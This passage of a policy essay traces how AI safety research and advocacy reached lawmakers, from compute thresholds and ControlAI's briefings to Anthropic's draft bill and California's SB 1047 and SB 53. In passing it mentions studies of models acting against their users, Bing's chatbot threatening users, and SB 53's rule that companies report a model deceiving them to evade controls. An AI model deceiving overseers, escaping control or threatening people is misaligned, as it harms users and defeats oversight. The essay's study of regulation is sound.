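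The federal government has since tried a different trigger. Under an executive order that CNAS (2026) analysed in June, agencies are to set a threshold through classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. These tests measure danger much more directly than compute does, and Heim and Koessler also wanted capability tests, but as the second step. As the first step, they lack the advantages of compute, because a company can't run a classified test itself and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In late July, officials were close to finishing a voluntary system of reviews before release, but it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

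Compute thresholds may yet return to federal law. In October 2026 a draft bill by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that the threshold was about a hundred times lower than the compute used to train the leading models and could give better-funded laboratories an edge.

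Sacks invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in the answer, as Anthropic does. But falling compute prices partly support his argument. Heim and Koessler cited a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that has held, the 7-million-dollar run of 2024 costs a little over 3 million now, which many start-ups can afford. A threshold of 10^25 would then no longer single out a few rich companies, and singling them out was one of the original reasons for using compute. A threshold of 10^26 would spare most start-ups for longer but leave a larger number of capable models unexamined.

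## Researchers and campaigners who brief lawmakers on AI risk unasked

Compute thresholds are the most successful AI policy idea that researchers have brought to lawmakers unasked, and few other ideas have gone from paper to law so fast. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have also tried open letters, think-tank papers, private briefings, fellowships that place experts in government offices, and draft bills for legislators to introduce. These efforts have clearly drawn politicians' attention, but it is much harder to find a decision that any of them changed.

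### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

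Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no specific policy, so it was easy to sign, but its effects are hard to trace. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act more than two years earlier, so she seems to have cited the statement to support an existing position rather than changed her mind because of it.

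The sentence has been more useful to later campaigners. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, cites it at the start of its statement for British politicians. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza). Open letters have since drawn wider support, and backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It is too early to connect the declaration to any decision.

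### Briefing politicians one at a time

ControlAI's staff ask politicians for meetings, explain why they think superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians took part in 126 of them, and only their staff attended the other 14.

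Early in ControlAI's campaign, MPs and their staff said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

lgonza and a co-author set this against eight other British campaigns and rank it among the fastest and cheapest. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclose, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They also start the clock in December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. The choice affects the ranking:

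| Campaign | Politicians signed | Time | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law (2005) | 412 | 42 months | 9.8 |
| ControlAI, counted from December 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU (2011) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, counted from September 2024 | 125 | 20 months | 6.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 | 66 months | 3.7 |

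The People's Pledge total includes only MPs, who make up only about half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories. Still, ControlAI had roughly three people working on a subject most politicians had never considered, while Friends of the Earth had 10 to 20 people working on an issue everyone already knew about.

It is less clear how much the briefings themselves persuaded politicians. About 48.5% of those who had not yet backed the campaign signed after a meeting. With a little over 160 meetings, that means several dozen signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more open than those who decline, as with the Brazilian mayors who attended the session on tax letters. ControlAI had no comparison group, and García Martínez attributes part of the growing interest to deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

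Signatures led to some parliamentary activity. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May.

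ControlAI has since used the same method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI says its work led to the hearings, which is plausible because its staff testified, but a hearing is still a request for information.

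### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried something similar in Washington with a more ambitious bill, a model law that would have required a licence for the most capable AI systems and independent auditors to evaluate them. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. They also brought AI safety teams to Congress to demonstrate the risks. CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025.

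A former employee said that nobody really knows whether the work had any impact. The best evidence is that congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills in three cases. One edit gave a safety office more powers, another protected the financial independence of safety officials, and the third gave new authority to agencies able to use it. Most campaigns can't show changes this specific, but edits to a draft matter little unless the bill passes. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only organisation listed as endorsing one on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps guard against engineered pathogens. This screening was still not mandatory in the United States in mid-2026, although the administration's AI plan had mentioned it.

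Jason Green-Lowe, who directed CAIP, argued that donors were wrong to fund more researchers than advocates. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In his view, AI companies have bad incentives and researchers have already worked out several ways to change them, but too few people take these ideas to Congress. He estimated that an average congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. García Martínez quotes his remark that publishing a paper with "extinction risk" in its title does not in itself reduce extinction risk.

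Former staff also accept some of the blame for the closure. CAIP hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early because they disagreed about its direction. Funders who turned it down worried that a weak advocacy group could use up the time politicians have for the subject, and that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. CAIP's defenders answer that politicians who attend one event tend to attend another, as Representative Bill Foster did, and that AI was becoming partisan anyway. The second answer is stronger, although it doesn't show that CAIP reduced the partisanship.

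### Advice in four pages

Another response to unread papers is to write the document an official would otherwise have to write. In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a British group, opened a competition for this kind of advice. It published forecasts on five subjects, including AI agents, effects on jobs and autonomous weapons. Entrants chose a political leader, set out that leader's options and recommended one, using a four-page template modelled on the submissions officials send to ministers.

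The organisers reasoned that policy advice consists of two predictions, one about what will happen and one about how much a measure would change it. Most think-tank papers leave both implicit, so writer and reader can agree on a recommendation while expecting different results. An explicit forecast also lets a minister check later whether the adviser was right.

The competition drew 29 entries. Judges with backgrounds in government, energy and national security graded them, and the organisers promised to help the best writers reach decision-makers. One entry covered India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market, and another covered how to prevent deaths from a disease outbreak started with a chatbot's help. The organisers have not reported that any government acted on an entry. The format addresses length and clarity, two of the most common complaints in surveys of officials. But nobody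 in government had asked for the advice, and the American cities that tested their own letters ignored most of the successful ones even though they had asked for advice.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

In July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, made the broadest case for advocacy, arguing that the main obstacle to reducing AI risk is a lack of political will. He said that too few people in power believe the problem exists, and that more research will not change this. He acknowledged that he has an interest in this conclusion, because his organisation's job is to brief officials.

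His first piece of evidence is that companies and governments ignore measures they already know about. SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would score 59%. He cites DNA screening as an example of the same delay in government.

He then counted how many politicians take the risk seriously. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with general human-level ability, and he judged only about three had gone much further. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised loss of control and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything comparable. In his experience, many senior officials have never discussed the subject.

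From this he concluded that officials need to hear the same message several times from people who don't work together. Even ten-minute doorstep conversations, which are among the most effective forms of political persuasion, move attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so one meeting with a minister's adviser will do almost nothing. Yet funders tend to turn down a second group because a first already covers an institution. He would move the field from 3.6 researchers per advocate to one researcher per advocate, or even to three advocates per researcher.

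Among the critics, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks early laws are likely to lock in the wrong rules and that the US government would administer them badly. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal can make things worse, because some people who hear that AI will be immensely powerful decide to build it first.

The best reply, though, is that political will is scarce but events often create it. The CeSIA head partly concedes that Anthropic's model Mythos may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risks than every civil society group combined. When an event does catch politicians' attention, somebody must have a workable measure ready, because officials who want to act will take what is available. The compute threshold probably got into the 2023 executive order this way. On this view, the years of research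 that seemed to have no effect produced the proposal.

García Martínez replies that officials need help understanding what an event means. After Mythos, those he met either worried only about hacking or asked whether it was all hype, so he thinks advocates need to have met them beforehand. That seems right, but it is a stronger argument for having both researchers and campaigners than for any particular ratio of them. He recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Campaigners can only answer that question if someone has worked out a measure in detail. García Martínez himself wants more research that turns concern into specific requirements, and more demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI models.

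### Donors who pay for policy staff

The researchers and advocates depend on a few donors, so the donors' views matter. The best-known criticism concerns fellowships. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that one billionaire's foundation was placing staff where Congress was writing the rules. They thought the fellows would steer legislators towards remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias, and perhaps towards licensing rules that large AI companies could meet more easily than small ones. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that they directed the fellows' work.

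Both positions can be true. A donor does not need to give instructions if it funds a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns. Earlier surveys suggest that officials with research experience use research more, so fellows probably have some effect on their offices. But a fellow's memos belong to the office, and outsiders rarely see them. Nobody has published good evidence on which decisions fellows changed, so fellowships are harder to assess than any of the other methods.

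Donors also have influence through what they don't fund. CAIP's former staff estimate that advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding. They attribute part of the gap to funders' backgrounds, since the main funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. US tax law is another reason, because gifts to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible and many foundations can't make them at all. Some funders have moved towards the advocates' position. Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving, has argued that many of the people research organisations might hire next would do more good in groups that train and recruit others.

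Groups that want a hearing from officials may also censor themselves, even when no donor or company asks them to. According to the head of CeSIA, about ten organisations that take catastrophic risk seriously wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. As a result, officials received a less candid account than the organisations would have given in private. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had removed the page on risks from its own website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets.

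### What company research leaves out

AI companies also produce much of the research that campaigners take to politicians. The head of CeSIA uses Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" in all his presentations because he thinks it is the best demonstration that leading models can act against their users. Politicians may therefore hear a company's findings from an independent advocate, so it is important to know what company research leaves out.

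For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted them into eight categories. The researchers divided credit for papers written at several institutions in proportion to each institution's share of the authors.

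The five companies published fewer papers on generative AI than the six universities (about 1,500 against about 3,600), but theirs were cited more (120,000 times against 79,000). The companies concentrated on work done before release, mainly training models to behave as intended and testing them. A separate keyword search for research on what happens after release found eight company papers on misinformation and nine on medical settings, against 53 from universities on each topic. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery, and no paper from either group dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots.

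Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a concern with existential risk that makes the model itself seem to be the danger. Their data can't confirm these motives. Universities neglected the same subjects nearly as much, though they lack the companies' usage records. The study also misses some work because its keyword search covered only titles and abstracts, and because the team excluded system cards, the reports in which companies publish many of their test results. Strauss and colleagues also have donors, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, so research that reaches lawmakers this way tends to have outside funding whichever risks it stresses.

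The gap matters for lawmakers because they can only act on harms that somebody has documented. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies open usage records to vetted researchers, with legal protection for both sides. Without such access, lawmakers will mostly see evidence about dangers that companies can test for in a laboratory.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can also send legislators a draft bill instead of a research paper. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks attacked its compute threshold from the industry side, while safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak.

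*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

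Advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's version weaker in two main respects. First, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that they would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Second, the bill would instruct the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the company and its users, but not the harm of leaving it on the market. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim judged the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models that escape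 containment and AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's published framework as a bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes his defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the damage threshold came straight from California law, that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that the company would rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz answered that courts can weigh costs and benefits for ordinary workplace hazards, but that some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court.

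In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account. He said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone further than it should have, and that he had not read the text himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He also claimed that Anthropic had promoted bills stronger than California's in five other states and had played a key role in Illinois's law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*, 2026). Some readers asked why the head of a private company was designing American law.

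If the offices did ask for the text, the draft began as a company's framework, on the supply-driven route, and then moved to the demand-driven one. The case also shows how capture could happen without anyone presenting a false finding. Anthropic proposed real duties for itself and its competitors, but it wrote the conditions under which the government could stop its products. According to Hashim, the company was protecting itself because the administration had already targeted it. That is a more sympathetic motive than greed, but it still serves the company's interest.

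Within days, advocates got Anthropic to promise changes, because people such as Bullock and Calvin knew the competing bill well enough to say which clauses were weaker and why. That is an argument for detailed policy research, though political interest in AI safety was also unusually high at the time. But the promise came from a company, and neither bill had become law by early December.

### From signatures to decisions

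*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in both countries. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

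The campaign succeeded in getting attention. Two years earlier ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and now dozens of legislators were publicly calling for its central demand. These politicians had read the case, cited it and tried to act on it, but they did not control the decision. In Britain a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law unless the government gives it time, and ministers mostly hear from other people. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. In meetings on AI at the technology ministry, industry outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. These counts show access to decision-makers, which does not prove influence.

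The Big Ask went further. Friends of the Earth also collected signatures on a non-binding motion, but its campaigners asked for one particular law. Eighteen months after the launch, the government added a climate bill to its legislative programme, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Climate change was already a familiar problem with broad public support for action by then, so the campaign may mainly have determined the form and timing of the law. Even so, the bill was a visible change in the government's programme.

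## California: a bill pushed by advocates, a commissioned report and a second bill

Friends of the Earth got its climate law because a government took up the bill. Advocates of AI regulation in California got a bill through the legislature in 2024, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics how the state should regulate frontier models. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law that advocates had also sponsored. The advocates' campaign and the commissioned report therefore both led to the same decision, and successive versions of the bill show some of what each contributed.

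### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its official sponsors were three outside groups: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold researchers had proposed in 2023. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance.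 If a model killed people or damaged property, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and federal politicians from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. According to Maria Bustamante in the legal newsletter IRIS, Wiener amended the bill in August on industry's advice, dropping a planned state division for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then approved it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

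In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about how its abilities are developing.

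Senator Scott Wiener's office answered that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary promises. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, saw a contradiction in the message. Newsom had written that California must adopt safety protocols, but he vetoed a bill that mainly required companies to publish and follow protocols of their own choosing.

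### The governor's working group

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom announced the veto and the expert group together. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Scholars from these three institutions wrote the report in a personal capacity, so their employers presumably bore most of the cost.

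The group decided how to interpret the governor's question. It kept to frontier models, left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, and took no position on any bill. No chapter of its report covered liability, although fines for harm had been a large part of SB 1047. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and explained in the final version on 17 June what it had changed. Publishing in this way would have made it hard for the governor's office to bury the findings or quietly rewrite them.

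Newsom could more plausibly have influenced the result through his choice of leaders. Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. She had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs, though the report's title page lists her only under Stanford. This doesn't show that she skewed the findings, and the final version expressed more concern about catastrophic risks than the draft had. The draft's reviewers also held a wide range of views, and included Markus Anderljung and Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the paper that proposed the 10^26 threshold. The commissioned report therefore drew on researchers who had earlier taken their ideas to governments without being asked.

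Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, but the group made no measurements of its own. It took its account of the technology from an international review by 96 experts, who disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* added test results that companies had published since the veto. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. In May Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group concluded that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

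The group based the rest of its argument on history. Scientists at ExxonMobil had forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative, and tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking. Without accusing AI companies of the same motives, the group concluded that companies know the most about their own products, so governments should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

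Based on that lesson, the report recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, security and testing. It called for legal protection for employees who report dangers and for outside researchers who test models without the company's permission. It also recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents and allowing users to do so. Finally, it recommended that any threshold that decides which companies a law covers should suit the law's purpose and be easy to change.

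### What the report added to SB 53

Wiener introduced a second bill, SB 53, early in 2025, while the group was still at work. It kept SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

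Wiener had said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work. His office later changed the bill to match the group's final report more closely, as Lima-Strong (2025) recounts in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. The new text is dated 8 July, three weeks after the report. On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added more to the bill, for reasons given in its *SB 53* (2025).

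| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 before the report | Mid-July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and test results | Developers should disclose more | Nothing | Developers publish both | Companies with over $500 million in revenue publish plans and summaries of results |
| Dangerous incidents | Developers must report, users may | Nothing | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Same deadlines, but reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and fewer incidents count |
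| Independent checks | Outside risk assessment is "essential" | Nothing | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits, but companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them, and consider including contractors | Protected | Employees and contractors protected | Only employees who handle safety risks protected |
| Public computing cluster | Outside its scope | Included | Included | Included |

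Some of the bill's July wording came from the report. The opening findings repeat, word for word, the report's sentence on how companies' internal research creates "a significant information asymmetry" between them and the public. The drafters also copied five of the group's eight principles, shortening some of them. This is good evidence that they had read the report, but a bill's findings impose no duties on anyone.

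A less conspicuous borrowing does have some legal effect. The law sets three criteria for updating its definitions, which were already in the July text. The working group had listed the same three in the same order, and they echo Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds. Most likely, an idea from unsolicited research reached the statute through a commissioned report.

Much of the rest had already appeared in SB 1047, which included written safety protocols, redacted copies for the public, audits and whistleblower protections. The July version of SB 53 brought these back but dropped the rules on how companies had to behave, such as the requirement to be able to shut a model down and the ban on releasing a dangerous one. Companies only had to describe what they did about such dangers. The report's main contribution seems to have been helping to determine which parts of the vetoed bill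 returned.

Legislators did not adopt some of the group's advice. The group wanted a legal "safe harbour" for researchers who probe models for flaws, because companies' terms of service let the companies ban or sue these researchers, but SB 53 does not include one. The group also found that developers were least open about what happens after release, scoring an average of 15% on an index of transparency about their models' effects. SB 53 requires little disclosure about this beyond incident reports.

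The Assembly committee followed only part of the group's advice on thresholds. The group had warned against relying on compute alone. The committee quoted this warning and, in response, added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million, so that the law would not cover start-ups. But the group had also cautioned against general thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The committee noted that the $100 million figure, which did not come from the group, had recently been mentioned by Anthropic in its own proposal, published on 7 July.

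### What the opposition got removed

Business groups kept pressing for changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it, and other groups opposed it outright. On 5 September, eight days before the final vote, Wiener narrowed the bill. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists 13 changes made to meet the opposition's concerns.

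The provision for independent audits was removed after seven weeks in the bill. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the new threshold. Contractors, including outside testers, lost their whistleblower protection. The July text would have made public companies' assessments of the risks from using models internally, but these became confidential summaries for the state.

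Wiener also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July version would have required companies to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The enacted law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The July committee had also wanted companies to report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, but the enacted law leaves this out. Companies must still report one kind of incident even if no one is hurt. If a model deceives a company to get around its controls, the company must report it if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

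Opponents could cite the report to support some of this narrowing. The working group had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because trivial reports had overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields. But it had also praised such systems for catching near misses, which would include a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

The trade associations also quoted the report against the bill. They argued that the revenue threshold ignored the group's warning about company size, and that the state should cover risky models from small developers too. The objection was reasonable, but a wider law would have had more opponents among start-ups. The associations cited the group's advice on security to argue against sending the state regular summaries of internal risks, although the group had only urged care in publishing the details of specific vulnerabilities.

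Advocates accepted the smaller bill. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored it. Supporters included the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and the Center for AI Policy, the Washington group that was by then running out of money. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

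### Evidence, cover or neither

When Newsom signed the bill, his office called it "responsive to the recommendations in the report" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). One of the law's own findings also cites the report as reflecting advances that could pose catastrophic risks (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On this account, the governor lacked evidence in 2024, commissioned a report to provide it, and acted on what it found.

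The timing and the copied sentences support part of that account, since the transparency duties entered the bill within weeks of the report. But most of the report's evidence was already available to officials. Its forecasts came from a public review in which experts disagreed, and its newest facts came from companies' own publications. It made no prediction of its own that could have answered people who rejected SB 1047 because nobody could predict AI's progress.

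The best reason to think the report served as political cover comes from Newsom's veto message. His two most specific criticisms of SB 1047 were that it covered only the largest models, which was his main complaint, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in risky settings. Both are also true of SB 53, which he signed and which puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies. The new bill did address another complaint, that SB 1047 applied strict standards even to basic functions, because SB 53 sets no safety standards. It also faced far less opposition. Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI said it was pleased.

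As political cover, the report made it easier for Newsom to sign a frontier AI law without seeming to reverse himself. It probably also made a second veto harder, because his own experts had written that the evidence of catastrophic risk was growing. While the bill awaited his decision, *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted that passage and noted that Newsom had convened the group.

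A narrower bill might also have passed without any report. The legislature didn't need persuading, since the Senate had passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and passed SB 53 by 29 to 8. The same advocates were still campaigning, and companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. In New York, both houses of the legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill with fines of up to $30 million, by July 2025, although the California report had not been commissioned for them. But New York's governor had not yet signed the bill, and the governor was the obstacle in California too.

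The drafts suggest that without the working group, California would probably have enacted the early version of SB 53, with whistleblower protections and a computing cluster. Wiener may have been holding back the transparency rules until the report gave him a reason to add them. If so, the report mainly affected when those rules returned and how acceptable they were to the governor. Without the advocates, however, there would have been no SB 1047 to veto and probably no report. They brought the subject to the governor's attention, and the working group then helped determine how much of their bill he would accept.

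The report's use fits more than one of Carol Weiss's categories. Newsom used it partly symbolically, while Wiener used it instrumentally, changing specific clauses after reading it. Lobbyists then got the clause on audits removed, although the expert group had called outside assessment essential. Once the governor and the companies had accepted a bill, the experts had little influence over its final details.

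### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider dispute. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, later one of the California report's two lead writers, and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They proposed that researchers first map the risks and measure the marginal risk of each, meaning how much AI adds to the danger already posed by tools such as search engines. Researchers and officials would then list possible policies and agree on when to use each one.

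Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. They were responding to Newsom's veto message and to a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

They first argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that unfold slowly across a society are harder to study in a laboratory than a model's test scores, so there will be less evidence about them however serious they are. A record without disasters also proves little about rare ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the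 tenth. For years, tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

Their second argument depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, because a mistaken ban does a lot of harm. But it is a reason to adopt labelling rules quickly, because they produce evidence, and the harm from a mistaken rule is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that governments could adopt at once, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the US federal government had fully met one of the 15.

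SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. Its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks was substantive, so by Casper and colleagues' reasoning Newsom could fairly ask for more evidence before accepting it. But a lack of evidence was no reason to reject the duty to publish safety protocols. SB 53 is roughly SB 1047 without the substantive rules. By a rough count, it meets six or seven of the 15 goals.

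Bommasani's side has largely accepted the argument for process rules. The California report, to which five of the 17 signatories contributed, recommends "evidence-generating" policy and uses the same tobacco and energy examples. It counts theory and forecasts as evidence, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani and another signatory for discussions.

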